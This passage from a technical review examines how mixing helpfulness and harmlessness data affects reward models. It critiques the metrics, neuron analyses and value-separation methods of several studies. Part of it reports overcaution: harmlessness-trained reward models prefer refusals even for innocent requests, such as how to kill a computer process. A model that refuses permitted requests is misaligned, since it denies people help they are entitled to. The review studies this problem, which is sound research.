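On HH-RLHF itself, mixing lowered the scores of the five smaller models by 3.5 to 6 points and that of the largest by about 1 point. On the harmlessness tasks, the five smaller mixed models scored 8 to 19 points below the harmless specialists. On the helpfulness tasks as a whole, no mixed model scored more than 2 points below the helpful specialist. Averaged over all six starting models, the mixed model came within 3 points of the helpful specialist on 13 of the 17 helpfulness tasks. It did 7 points worse on the easy part of MT-Bench, which has only 28 pairs, and 7 points better on a mathematics task with 447 pairs.

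The mixed models behave much like helpful models that have partly learned to be harmless. This could be because helpfulness data made up the larger share of the mix. But Tanwar and Atanasova didn't vary the shares, so harmlessness might also be easier to lose for some other reason.

Mixing barely harmed the largest model, which is encouraging, but one model is weak evidence for a trend. Mixing harmed GPT-2 large more than GPT-2 medium, and results varied a good deal across GPT-2 large's three mixed runs.

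### What the specialists are good at

Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that mixed reward models often do worse than specialists. This is true when the models are compared task by task, but the significance of the result depends on how the specialists outperform them.

XSTest, one of the safety tests in RewardBench, includes dangerous requests that a chatbot should refuse. It also includes innocent questions that a chatbot should answer despite their alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process.

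| Reward model | Correct when it should prefer the refusal | Correct when it should prefer the answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51.4% |
| Harmless | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52.2% |
| Mixed | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

A reward model that always preferred refusals, whatever the prompt, would score 100% on prompts that should be refused and 0% on prompts that should be answered, averaging 50%. The harmless specialist does barely better than that, and the helpful specialist does barely better than a model that always preferred answers. Only the mixed model can distinguish the two kinds of prompt. On RM-Bench, which also takes these prompts from XSTest, the helpful specialist averages 50%, the harmless specialist 54% and the mixed model 71%.

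Each specialist beats the mixed model on one kind of prompt, but a developer who wanted a sensible chatbot would choose the mixed model. The harmless specialist leads on the average of the eight harmlessness tasks (71% to 61%) largely because five of them reward only refusals and two reward only answers. If the two kinds of prompt had equal weight, the order would reverse. At 1.7 billion parameters the two models nearly tie, but they behave very differently. On dangerous requests, the mixed model preferred the refusal 69% of the time, while the specialist almost always did. On XSTest's innocent prompts, the mixed model preferred the answer 68% of the time, compared with 4% for the specialist.

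Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that a reward model can separate two influences on people's choices only if the training data contain them in all combinations, which may help explain why the specialists make such crude distinctions. If every work-related question gets a formal answer, for example, nobody can tell from the data whether people like formality or just expect it at work. The harmlessness comparisons come from crowdworkers who were trying to provoke harmful replies, so they contain few innocent requests from which a reward model could learn when not to prefer refusals. The helpfulness comparisons add many innocent requests, but probably few that sound dangerous, and the mixed models still get about a third of those wrong.

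The harmless specialists also did surprisingly well on the four adversarial versions of LLMBar, a helpfulness benchmark that tests whether a reward model prefers an answer that follows the instruction to one that doesn't. In these versions, the worse answer tends to look attractive. The harmless specialists chose correctly 64–74% of the time, while the helpful and mixed models scored between 21% and 43%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to deceptive answers.

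The harmless models may instead have a general bias toward plain or unforthcoming answers. On the easy part of AlpacaEval, where the better answer comes from GPT-4 Turbo and the worse one from the much weaker Alpaca 7B, these models scored the worse answer higher 82% of the time. Such a bias would produce both results, because it helps when the attractive answer is wrong and hurts when that answer is right. If this explanation is right, the mixed models lost a bias that happened to suit one test rather than losing a skill.

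### Weaker scores

Tanwar and Atanasova also found that even when the mixed models chose correctly, their scores clustered closer to zero than the specialists' did. This is roughly what one would expect, since split labels shrink score gaps.

They describe the small score gaps as weaker calibration, but small gaps aren't a fault in themselves. A reward model is well calibrated if answers given a 70% chance of being preferred are preferred 70% of the time. The smaller mixed models are less accurate than the specialists, so their score gaps should be smaller. In 2022, Bai and colleagues found that a model trained only on helpfulness was very well calibrated, while a mixed one was slightly under-confident, meaning that people preferred its higher-scored answers a little more often than the gaps predicted.

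A developer can easily correct a uniform loss of confidence. Halving every score has the same effect on the trained chatbot as doubling the penalty strength $\beta$, so halving $\beta$ cancels it. Uneven shrinkage would be more serious. If the gaps between scores shrank more for safety prompts than for ordinary ones, training would put too little weight on safety, and no single value of $\beta$ would correct that.

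### What retention measures

To express how much the specialists' abilities survive mixing, Tanwar and Atanasova define *behavioural retention*. It takes the test items that at least one specialist got right and gives the share of them that the mixed model also got right:

$$\text{Retention} = \frac{|C_M \cap (C_H \cup C_S)|}{|C_H \cup C_S|}$$

Here $C_M$, $C_H$ and $C_S$ are the sets of items that the mixed, helpful and harmless models got right. Retention averaged 0.57 on the helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on the harmlessness tasks. It ranged from 0.96 on the hard part of AlpacaEval to 0.24 on one of the adversarial LLMBar tasks. They infer that mixing preserves coarse behaviour, such as simple refusals, but degrades subtler abilities.

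Some retention can arise by chance, so a retention of 0.57 does not show that mixing destroyed 43% of what the specialists knew. If the mixed model's successes were unrelated to the specialists', it would get the same share of items right whether or not a specialist had succeeded on them, and its retention would equal its ordinary accuracy. Three models that picked between two answers at random would have a retention of about 0.5, even though they had no knowledge to retain. With four answers per item, as in RewardBench 2, retention would be about 0.25.

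The mixed models' retention is close to their accuracy on most tasks.

| Task | Mixed model's accuracy | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, hard | 94% | 0.96 |
| MT-Bench, hard | 64% | 0.68 |
| LLMBar, adversarial neighbours | 21% | 0.24 |
| Staying on topic (RewardBench 2) | 19% | 0.25 |
| Precise instructions (RewardBench 2) | 23% | 0.39 |
| Average of 17 helpfulness tasks | 50% | 0.57 |
| Refusing offensive requests | 87% | 0.87 |
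| XSTest, should refuse | 86% | 0.86 |
| XSTest, should answer | 64% | 0.68 |
| Do Not Answer | 31% | 0.33 |
| Average of 8 harmlessness tasks | 61% | 0.62 |

Much of the match on the harmlessness tasks follows from arithmetic. The harmless specialist got 98.7% of XSTest's dangerous prompts right, so the items that at least one specialist got right are nearly the whole test. Given the mixed model's accuracy of 86.1%, retention had to fall between roughly 0.86 and 0.87, regardless of how mixing had affected the model.

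On the helpfulness tasks, retention exceeds accuracy by about 6 points on average. The mixed model therefore does somewhat better on items that a specialist also gets right, as expected if some items are easier. The gap is largest, at 17 points, for precise instructions, where all three kinds of model scored about as well as guessing.

When the mixed model scores near or below chance on a task, low retention adds very little to the accuracy figure. On the adversarial LLMBar task with a retention of 0.24, the mixed model was right 21% of the time and the helpful specialist 23%. The mixed model's accuracy is enough to show that it failed to pick up the harmless specialist's success on that task.

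The measure could still be useful with a baseline. Tanwar and Atanasova trained each reward model with three seeds, so they could calculate what fraction of one helpful model's successes another helpful model retains. If that fraction were also around 0.6, ordinary variation between training runs would explain most of the apparent loss, whereas a value of 0.9 would suggest that mixing is much more destructive.

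### Neurons that push both ways

Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for the cause inside the reward models. A neuron is a single unit in the network, and its activation is the number it passes on for a given input. They ranked the neurons in each specialist by average activation on the data for its aim and treated the top 10% as associated with that aim. Most of these neurons were in the later layers.

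They then set those neurons' activations to zero and repeated the tests. Without its harmlessness neurons, the harmless model lost 12 points on the harmlessness tasks and gained slightly on the helpfulness tasks. Without its helpfulness neurons, the helpful model lost 7 points on the helpfulness tasks and gained about 5 on the harmlessness tasks. They conclude that the harmlessness neurons promote harmlessness and inhibit helpfulness, and that the helpfulness neurons do the reverse.

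The losses are good evidence that the neurons matter. The gains are weak evidence of inhibition, because damaging a model in almost any way would produce them. The helpful model started at 0.2% on refusing dangerous requests, so far below chance that it had little room to do anything but improve. Across RewardBench's 17 tasks that compare two answers, switching off the neurons moved the two specialists' accuracy closer to 50% in 33 of 34 cases. The harmless model fell from 98.7% to 71% on XSTest's dangerous prompts and rose from 5.8% to 33% on the innocent ones, and its reward scores bunched together near zero. These changes are all consistent with a weaker signal.

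Tanwar and Atanasova compared their choice of neurons with a random choice, which did less damage. To show inhibition, they would need a comparison that damages a model's performance on its own aim as much as their choice did, but does not improve its performance on the other aim.

About half of the neurons associated with either helpfulness or harmlessness are associated with both, compared with 30% for a random selection spread across the layers in the same way. Switching off these shared neurons in the mixed model lowered its score by 10 points on the harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on the helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons specific to one aim lowered it by between 0 and 1.2 points. Part of this difference comes from group size. If half of the combined set is shared, and the two specialists' sets are equally large, the shared group has twice as many neurons as either of the others.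 But that can't explain an effect around ten times as large on the harmlessness tasks.

To find out what the shared neurons do, they used *activation patching*, copying activations from a specialist into the mixed model while it scored the same answers. They did this once with the helpful specialist and once with the harmless one. They scored a task +1 if both patches changed the mixed model's accuracy on it in the same direction, and −1 if the changes were in opposite directions.

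| Activations copied | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared neurons | −0.50 | −0.04 |
| Random neurons, for comparison with the shared ones | +0.38 | +0.09 |
| Neurons specific to one aim | +0.38 | +0.03 |

On the harmlessness tasks, the shared neurons push the mixed model in opposite directions, depending on which specialist supplied the activations. None of the eight tasks had a positive score. On the helpfulness tasks, the shared neurons have almost no effect either way. This matches the accuracy figures, where most of the accuracy loss from mixing was on the harmlessness tasks.

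Tanwar and Atanasova think competition between the two aims for the same neurons is a key cause of the mixed models' poorer performance. The patching shows that the specialists' opposite scoring of refusals runs through these neurons, but not that sharing them causes mistakes. A good mixed model has to score the refusal higher for one prompt and the answer higher for another, and neurons that can push the score either way may be how it does so. Two tests could distinguish these explanations. If competition is the cause, the opposition should be weaker in SmolLM2-1.7B, which lost little accuracy from mixing, and forcing the two aims to use different neurons should improve the smaller models.

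### Training further on one aim

Wu and colleagues measure conflict by how training a reward model further on one ability affects its other abilities. Their metric, *Alignment Dimension Conflict*, uses a dataset whose comparisons are sorted by aim, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

They first train a reward model on the whole dataset and record its accuracy $u_s$ on each aim $s$. They then make a copy for each of the $n$ aims, train copy $i$ further on aim $i$ alone, and record its new accuracy $\bar u_{i,s}$ on every aim. The metric ignores improvements, squares the drops on the other aims and averages them:

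$$\text{Conflict} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{s \neq i} \big(\min\{\bar u_{i,s} - u_s,\, 0\}\big)^2$$

With two aims, for example, drops of 6 and 10 points would give a conflict of $(36 + 100)/2 = 68$.

The Hummer paper reports on reward models trained from Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and its own Hummer dataset. Hummer-F is a smaller version that leaves out the least clear comparisons. For Hummer, the paper also tests "hybrid sampling", which keeps adjusting the training mixture to include more data for whichever aim the model is doing worst on. The last column of the table shows the square root of the metric, which is easier to read because it is a typical drop in accuracy.

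| Dataset | Aims | Conflict | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2 | 85.0 | 9.2 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 67.2 | 8.2 |
| Hummer, ordinary sampling | 6 | 14.4 | 3.8 |
| Hummer, hybrid sampling | 6 | 11.0 | 3.3 |
| Hummer-F, ordinary sampling | 6 | 12.9 | 3.6 |
| Hummer-F, hybrid sampling | 6 | 9.6 | 3.1 |

Wu and colleagues' results don't support their claim that, even without hybrid sampling, the existing datasets have eight to ten times as much conflict as theirs. With hybrid sampling, HH-RLHF has 7.7 times as much conflict as Hummer, and UltraFeedback has 6.1 times as much. The ratios are 5.9 and 4.7 without hybrid sampling, which is the fairer comparison of the data. The only ratio that reaches eight is 8.8, for HH-RLHF against Hummer-F with hybrid sampling. Squaring the drops also makes the contrast look larger than it is. With ordinary sampling, the typical drop is 9.2 points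 for HH-RLHF and 3.8 for Hummer, a factor of 2.4.

That is still a substantial difference, but it may not come from less conflict between values. Hummer's six aims include accuracy and empathy but not harmlessness, so it lacks the field's best-known conflict. HH-RLHF contains that conflict, between helpfulness and harmlessness. The comparison therefore shows that a dataset without it scores lower, but not that better construction can resolve it. Wu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to choose qualities that overlapped as little as possible. Each pair in Hummer belongs to only one aim, so an answer that is deeper but less concise can't be preferred under one aim and rejected under another.

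The metric can also rise without any conflict. Neural networks tend to get worse at tasks they are no longer trained on, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Wu and colleagues trained the shared model for 1,000 steps and then each copy for another 4,000 on a single aim, which is long enough for substantial forgetting. Forgetting should be worst when the aims come with different kinds of prompts, as they do in HH-RLHF. Training another copy on unrelated comparisons for the same number of steps would show how much of the drop is due to forgetting.

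Chance also raises the score a little, because the metric counts drops in accuracy and ignores gains. If accuracies fluctuated with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and no average change, the metric would come to $\sigma^2/2$. With 1,000 test comparisons per aim and an accuracy of about 70%, sampling error could contribute up to about 2, which is negligible for HH-RLHF but a noticeable part of Hummer's score of 11.

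Lower conflict didn't clearly produce a better reward model. With ordinary sampling, the model trained on Hummer, the dataset with less conflict, scored 68.6% on RewardBench, and the model trained on UltraFeedback scored 68.3%, though Hummer is the smaller dataset. Hybrid sampling raised the Hummer model's score to 71.5%.

Wu and colleagues also tested safety directly by counting how often a reward model scored an unsafe answer above a safe one, the same kind of test that Siththaranjan and colleagues used. This rate started at about 46% for all the models. The table gives the most telling changes, in percentage points, after further training on one aim.

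| Dataset | Further training on | Change in how often unsafe answers win |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | +6.2 |
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | −22.5 |
| UltraFeedback | Following instructions | +8.5 |
| Hummer, hybrid sampling | Accuracy | +3.6 |
| Hummer, hybrid sampling | Empathy | −11.7 |

The paper's text gives the worst increase as 10.4% for UltraFeedback and below 3% for Hummer, but its results table gives 8.5 and 3.6. Hummer's increase is smaller in both cases, so someone who tunes a Hummer model for one quality probably puts safety at less risk than someone who tunes an UltraFeedback model to follow instructions.

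The starting point is odd, however, because a reward model that prefers the unsafe answer 46% of the time can barely tell safe from unsafe. This was true even of the one trained on HH-RLHF. Siththaranjan and colleagues also started from Llama-2-7B, and their ordinary model trained on both halves of HH-RLHF preferred the harmful answer only 25% of the time. Wu and colleagues' models may have learned little about safety after 1,000 steps, so the later changes are better evidence of what models learn from each aim than of models losing safety they once had.

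### Whether size solves the problem

In 2022, Bai and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on sets of 42,000 comparisons. They varied the share of harmlessness comparisons from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, while keeping the total amount of data fixed.

The larger models were much less sensitive to the proportions of helpfulness and harmlessness data. Their average accuracy on the two aims rose steeply as soon as the data contained some of each, then stayed nearly flat across the middle of the range. The small models' average accuracy had a distinct peak at a particular balance. A second experiment kept the data fixed and gave the harmlessness comparisons more weight in the loss. Raising that weight tenfold lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model and 1.5% in the largest.

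Bai and colleagues thought that larger models might be better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. They also mixed their data with comparisons of summaries, and the large models did as well on both as models specialized in one or the other. Mixing in itself therefore didn't seem to reduce performance, and they considered the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness fairly unusual. Small models lose general ability in this kind of training, and in a footnote about that separate result, they warned that studying only small models could mislead people about large ones. The warning applies equally to reward models with 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

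No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare helpful, harmless and mixed reward models above 1.7 billion parameters, so the recent evidence for larger models is indirect. The nearest earlier test, by Siththaranjan and colleagues, used models with 7 billion parameters. The mixed model was 4.4 points less accurate on helpfulness than the model trained only for helpfulness, but the researchers had deliberately made half of the labels follow the opposite aim.

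*Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) includes a small, clean experiment with three reward models of 8 billion parameters. One was trained on 10,000 comparisons of counselling replies, one on 10,000 comparisons of general answers, and one on 5,000 of each. The mixed model scored 95.8% on counselling, against 96.3% for the counselling model, and 89.6% on RewardBench, against 88.8% for the general model. It roughly matched both with half as much data of each kind. Good counselling and good general answers don't conflict, though, so the experiment repeats the finding about summaries at a modern scale but doesn't test the effect of mixing helpfulness and harmlessness.

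*WorldPM* (2025) trained preference models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models did better on tests with well-defined answers. On tests of open-ended preferences, including votes from Chatbot Arena, there was no clear trend with size, and more training data didn't reduce the error. The study didn't compare mixed data with separate data, but its results suggest that larger models may not resolve every kind of disagreement. Size probably helps models recognise harmful requests, since that task has fairly well-defined answers, but what people will like is often less predictable.

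Other experiments train language models but don't test a reward model. *AutoMixAlign* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback combined with safety data. A model trained only on the safety data got a perfect score on a toxic-language test but became less helpful. Ordinary mixing also made the model considerably less helpful, but giving the two datasets equal weight largely avoided this. So the balance between datasets can still matter at 7 billion parameters, at least in this kind of training.

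One result in the same paper suggests that aims can interfere even when they aren't opposed, as with helpfulness and good code. When general preference data was combined with coding data, the model trained on the ordinary mixture scored 38% on one coding test, compared with 52% for the coding specialist and 50% for the model before this training.

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) found a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where language models were rewarded for several qualities at once on mathematics problems. With one algorithm, accuracy fell in 19 of 30 runs and was the only quality to get worse. Eighteen of those runs used two models from the same family, Qwen2.5. Larger models didn't always avoid the problem. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters fell from 67% accuracy to 51% in one run, while Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and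 8 billion parameters improved on all the qualities together.

That paper also includes the kind of control that the Hummer experiments lack. To check whether accuracy fell because this training is unstable even with a single aim, the researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on accuracy alone. It finished at 53.5%, compared with 35.9% when it was trained on the other qualities too, so most of the damage in that model came from combining the aims. But the aims were qualities such as accuracy and clarity, which a good solution can have together, so interference during training doesn't by itself show that the data contain contradictory values.

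## Training with the values kept apart or named

If mixing values damages a reward model, developers could train a separate model for each value, or train one model with the value behind each label included as an input. Researchers have tried both, though often by training language models directly on the labels, without a reward model. Those experiments show whether a network can learn conflicting values, but not whether a reward model would score answers correctly.

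### Two rankings and a limit on harm

Dai and colleagues had annotators rank each pair of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The annotators also marked each answer as safe or harmful, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories.

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model $R$. The harmlessness rankings train a "cost model" $C$, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. Rankings alone can't tell the cost model where harm begins, because they fix only the differences between scores. Dai and colleagues therefore add a term to the loss for each answer:

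$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y)\, C(x,y)\big)$$

Here $s(y)$ is $+1$ if annotators marked the answer harmful and $-1$ if they marked it safe. This term pushes the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, so zero becomes the boundary between them.

The chatbot then learns to be as helpful as possible while keeping average harm under a limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

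The developer chooses how much harm to tolerate by setting $d$, and a higher value makes the limit stricter. To enforce the limit, training subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward and keeps adjusting $\lambda$. It rises when the average cost is over the limit, which gives harm more weight relative to helpfulness, and falls when the average cost is under the limit.

A limit on the average cost can still allow a very harmful answer. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, which satisfies the limit when $d$ is 0. Dai and colleagues would have preferred a limit on every answer, but they found that hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning.

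They applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. They report that human evaluators found it more helpful and less harmful afterwards, and that adjusting the weight during training worked better than fixing it in advance.

Their data also improve on HH-RLHF because both rankings cover the same pairs of answers, so the helpfulness model also learns from dangerous requests and the cost model also learns from innocent ones. This should help prevent the crude rules that Tanwar and Atanasova found in their specialist reward models, such as preferring a refusal whatever the request. But the safety labels need a boundary that applies to everyone, and career advice has no such boundary between bold and too bold.

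### One expert per value

Most datasets don't have a separate ranking for each value, but some have scores. Kim and Lee (2026), in *MAPES*, use UltraFeedback, which rates every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. They assign each comparison to the value on which the chosen answer leads by the most:

$$v^* = \arg\max_v \,(s_v^+ - s_v^-)$$

Here $s_v^+$ and $s_v^-$ are the chosen and rejected answers' scores on value $v$. If the chosen answer scores 3 points higher on honesty and 1 point higher on every other value, Kim and Lee assign the comparison to honesty. If the chosen answer doesn't score higher on any value, they discard the comparison.

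This is much like the sorting behind the Hummer dataset and relies on the same guess about what decided each label. Ties are likely because the scores are whole numbers, and Kim and Lee break them in a fixed order, with helpfulness first and honesty second. Some of the 14,169 comparisons assigned to helpfulness may therefore be just as much about another value. Truthfulness received only 5,749 comparisons. After setting some data aside for validation, Kim and Lee cut all four groups to the size of the smallest, 5,457 comparisons each.

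The sorting also loses information about conflicts between values. Suppose the chosen answer is more helpful but less honest than the rejected one. The comparison goes to the helpfulness group, so the honesty expert isn't trained on it, even though the rejected answer was more honest. Ranking the answers separately for helpfulness and honesty would have recorded both differences.

Kim and Lee use DPO to train four experts, one for each value. Each expert is a small set of extra parameters added to the same language model, and its prompts name the value and a target score. They then merge the experts. First, they keep only the largest fifth of each expert's changes to the model. Second, where the experts would move a parameter in opposite directions, they keep only the changes in the direction with the larger total. Finally, they average the remaining changes, giving more weight to an expert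 whose change should make its own value's preferred answers more likely.

After merging, the model trains on all four values together for the final quarter of the training steps, with a penalty for diverging from the experts' combined predictions. The table shows average scores on five benchmarks for versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained on the same 21,828 comparisons.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
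| None | 41.2 |
| Ordinary DPO | 42.3 |
| Four experts, with comparisons assigned at random | 45.3 |
| One expert for all four values | 46.0 |
| Four experts, simply averaged, with no further training | 46.4 |
| Full method | 49.0 |

The full method beats ordinary DPO by 6.7 points, but a single expert achieves more than half of that gain. The single expert's advantage over DPO must come from parts of the method other than combining experts, such as naming the value in the prompt or giving more weight to clear comparisons. Splitting the work between four experts and averaging them adds only 0.4 points to the single expert's score, although the four-expert version had a quarter less training. Kim and Lee's own merging rule, with no further training, scored 35.7, which is worse than the untrained model. Their rule therefore depends on the joint training that follows it, whereas simple averaging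 works without any.

Nearly two-thirds of the lead over DPO also comes from one small benchmark, HHH-Alignment, which has about 120 questions on honesty and helpfulness. On the HH-RLHF helpfulness test, the full method led by just 0.7 points. Much of the remaining lead comes from TruthfulQA, and most of its questions also appear among the training prompts. That overlap applies to every method compared, though, and the full method did about as well on the questions that weren't in the training prompts.

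Kim and Lee also measured whether training on the four values would change the model's parameters in different directions. For each value, they calculated the parameter change that would most increase the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. The cosine similarity between these changes averaged 0.51, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated directions and −1 opposite ones, and it was positive for all six pairs of values. About 71% of the parameters they examined would be raised for at least one value and lowered for at least one other. If the directions were random, the figure would be 87.5%.

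Kim and Lee acknowledge that these measurements don't show that improving one value must harm another. The values in UltraFeedback seem largely compatible, so the results provide little evidence about opposed values. Merging a bold expert with a cautious one might cancel out what each had learned.

### Whether a named score measures the named value

Keeping values apart is useful only if each score measures what its name suggests. ArmoRM, a public reward model, gives every answer 19 scores with names such as helpfulness and verbosity, then combines them using weights that depend on the prompt. In an informal audit on 800 comparisons from HH-RLHF, only one of the 19 scores ranked the preferred answer higher at least 65% of the time, the standard chosen for the audit. The helpfulness score ranked the preferred answer higher only 43% of the time.

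Three of the other 18 scores favoured the preferred answer 57–61% of the time, which is very unlikely to be chance with 800 comparisons. The poor result for helpfulness may not be a fault in the score, because the comparisons pooled the two halves of HH-RLHF, and in the harmlessness half the less helpful answer is often the right choice.

The same scores did much better on other data. Of the 19, 17 met the standard on RewardBench and 18 met it on comparisons built from HelpSteer2, where people had rated each answer on several qualities. The figure for the verbosity score rose from 39% on HH-RLHF to 95% on pairs that differed mainly in verbosity. A reward model's named scores therefore need testing on answers that differ mainly in the named quality.

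Even this test left some doubt about whether the helpfulness score measures helpfulness in particular. On pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, it was right 67% of the time, and several scores for other qualities did at least as well. ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness and correctness were also strongly correlated (0.94), so a developer who gave more weight to one would also be rewarding the other.

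### Training on both sides of a dilemma

The alternative is to have one model learn both values and tell it which to apply. Wang and colleagues test this on VCD, their dataset of dilemmas between opposed values. Their method, *preference-paired fine-tuning*, uses records in which the same scenario $x$ appears with two named preferences, $p^+$ and $p^-$, and an answer that suits each:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-w_+ \log \pi(y^+ \mid x, p^+) \;-\; w_- \log \pi(y^- \mid x, p^-)\Big]$$

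Here $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the two answers, and neither is treated as rejected. The language model $\pi$ learns to give the bold answer when the prompt names risk-taking and the cautious answer when the prompt names risk-aversion. The weights $w_+$ and $w_-$ set how much each answer counts.

The table shows accuracy on the pick-the-best test when the target is the first value of a pair, such as risk-taking, and then when it is the second.

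| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% / 55.5% | 48.3% / 63.5% | 57.9% / 74.1% |
| First value only | 94.2% / 64.4% | 85.3% / 35.3% | 70.4% / 58.7% |
| Second value only | 66.6% / 88.3% | 33.7% / 85.6% | 34.4% / 80.4% |
| Both, ordinary fine-tuning | 90.1% / 83.1% | 85.1% / 74.2% | 52.1% / 67.5% |
| Both, paired method | 91.7% / 86.0% | 88.3% / 81.8% | 77.5% / 72.4% |

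A model that ignored the target value would pick the same option for both values, so it would get one right and the other wrong, averaging 50%. The untrained Llama model averages 51.9%, barely better. Training on one value teaches Llama to choose the option that fits that value, but the model makes many more mistakes when asked for the other. The smaller Qwen model does worse than chance on the value it wasn't trained on. This makes sense, because a model trained on only one preference can learn it without using its name.

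For Llama and the smaller Qwen model, most of the improvement comes from training on both values. Llama's average rises from 79.3% when trained on the first value only to 86.6% with ordinary fine-tuning on both, and to 88.9% with the paired method. The smaller Qwen model's average rises from 60.3% to 79.6% and then 85.1%.

The larger Qwen model doesn't fit this pattern. It averaged 59.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on both sides, below the 66.0% it scored with no training, while the paired method reached 75.0%. The paired loss can't easily explain this gap, because ordinary fine-tuning minimises the same average loss if the weights are equal and the records are the same. The paired method then differs only in processing both sides of a scenario in the same update.

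Wang and colleagues argue that simultaneous updates keep the order of the examples from affecting the result, but by their own calculation the order matters only through a term proportional to the square of the learning rate, which was very small. The ordinary version may have differed in some other way, since they don't describe how they built it. Standard DPO on both sides averaged 73.3% with the same Qwen model, so the paired loss isn't essential for good results with that model.

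Their theoretical argument also supports including both sides more than it supports the new loss function. They treat preferences as points in a space and assume that a model's loss changes gradually from one point to the next. Any point on the line between two preferences is within half the line's length of one end, so training a model well at both ends limits how much higher its loss can be in between. This holds for any method that trains well at both ends. The guarantee is weak when the ends are far apart, as boldness and caution presumably are.

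The paper's summary also reports a "44.76% improvement" in matching individual users after seeing a little of their history. The same number appears in the results as the smaller Qwen model's average accuracy on the test of selecting every suitable option. Models of that size trained on one value with ordinary fine-tuning scored 22–28% on that test, so the improvement there was about 17 to 23 percentage points.

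Naming both values did not obviously reduce general ability. The trained models scored within about 1.5 points of the original models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But training on one pair of values didn't carry over to the others. A model trained only on the risk pair did well on risk and poorly on the other three pairs, while training on all four gave more even results.

A stronger model may need no training to follow a named value. In *Geometry of Values*, Agarwal and Choudhury (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini dilemmas between honesty, justice and autonomy. Without instructions, it chose honesty over autonomy 70% of the time in English. When the prompt stated which value to put first, it complied in 73–99% of English dilemmas, depending on the values and their order. In Hindi, it followed instructions about honesty and justice only 57–62% of the time.

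Agarwal and Choudhury also found that AI-written dilemmas can be unreliable. GPT-4o wrote their 12,000 dilemmas, and some of the options didn't fit the intended value or had the wrong label. These errors matter because a model can't learn to follow a named value from answers that don't express it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then proposed edits to 4,055 of the dilemmas, about a third, though some of these edits concerned only wording or formatting.

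### Giving a reward model the context

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues tested naming the values on reward models themselves in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024). They had GPT-4 Turbo create more than 20,000 records in which the preference between two answers reverses when the context changes. One prompt is a request for an essay about why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first answer covers nutrition and history, and the second covers the economics of the food industry. Which answer is better depends on whether the context specifies nutritional facts or economic impact.

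Without the context, a reward model can't do better than chance. An existing 7-billion-parameter model matched the labels 51% of the time without the context and 87% with it. After Pitis and colleagues trained the model on their data, its accuracy with context rose to 98.5%. People who checked 100 of the records agreed with 97% of the labels, so the task is easy once the context is known.

This is the clearest evidence that a reward model can learn contradictory labels when it has the right information. But the contexts were short descriptions of what a good answer should contain, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote everything so that the preferred answer would be unambiguous. On another dataset, whose contexts were longer instructions for how a chatbot should behave, the trained model reached 79%.

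Real preference data rarely come with the context. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 guess a context for each of 1,000 Chatbot Arena votes from the prompt and the two answers. This raised the trained model's accuracy from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 was also given the person's vote, accuracy rose to 90.9%, but the context it wrote could have revealed the vote.

Pitis and colleagues express the problem as a limit on the reward model's error. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true gap between two answers' scores in context $c$, and $\hat\Delta_c$ the gap that the reward model predicts. If the model guesses that the context is $\hat c$, then

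$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \;\le\; |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|.$$

The first term on the right is the error the model would make even with the correct context, and the second is the change in its prediction caused by inferring the wrong context. The second term can be large when values are opposed. Suppose leaving for the start-up should score 2 points higher than staying for a bold person and 2 points lower for a cautious one. A reward model that ignores the context and predicts no gap is off by 2 for everyone. A model that has learned both preferences perfectly is off by 4 when it classifies a cautious person as bold.

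A reward model can predict a user's preferences more accurately when given a profile inferred from that user's past choices. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label the test data and a few training examples as five invented users would, then write a profile of each user from some of the labelled training examples. Without a profile, the trained reward model predicted the users' preferences correctly 53% of the time on average. Accuracy rose to 64% with profiles based on two choices, 76% with profiles based on 32 choices, and 80% with the users' true profiles.

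Users whose preferences conflicted with the model's defaults benefited most. For one such user, accuracy rose from 31% with no profile to 82% with the true one. For a user whose preferences were closer to the defaults, it rose from 78% to 92%. This supports the argument that pooled training serves unusual users worst, although these users were simulated by a single AI model and real people are less consistent.

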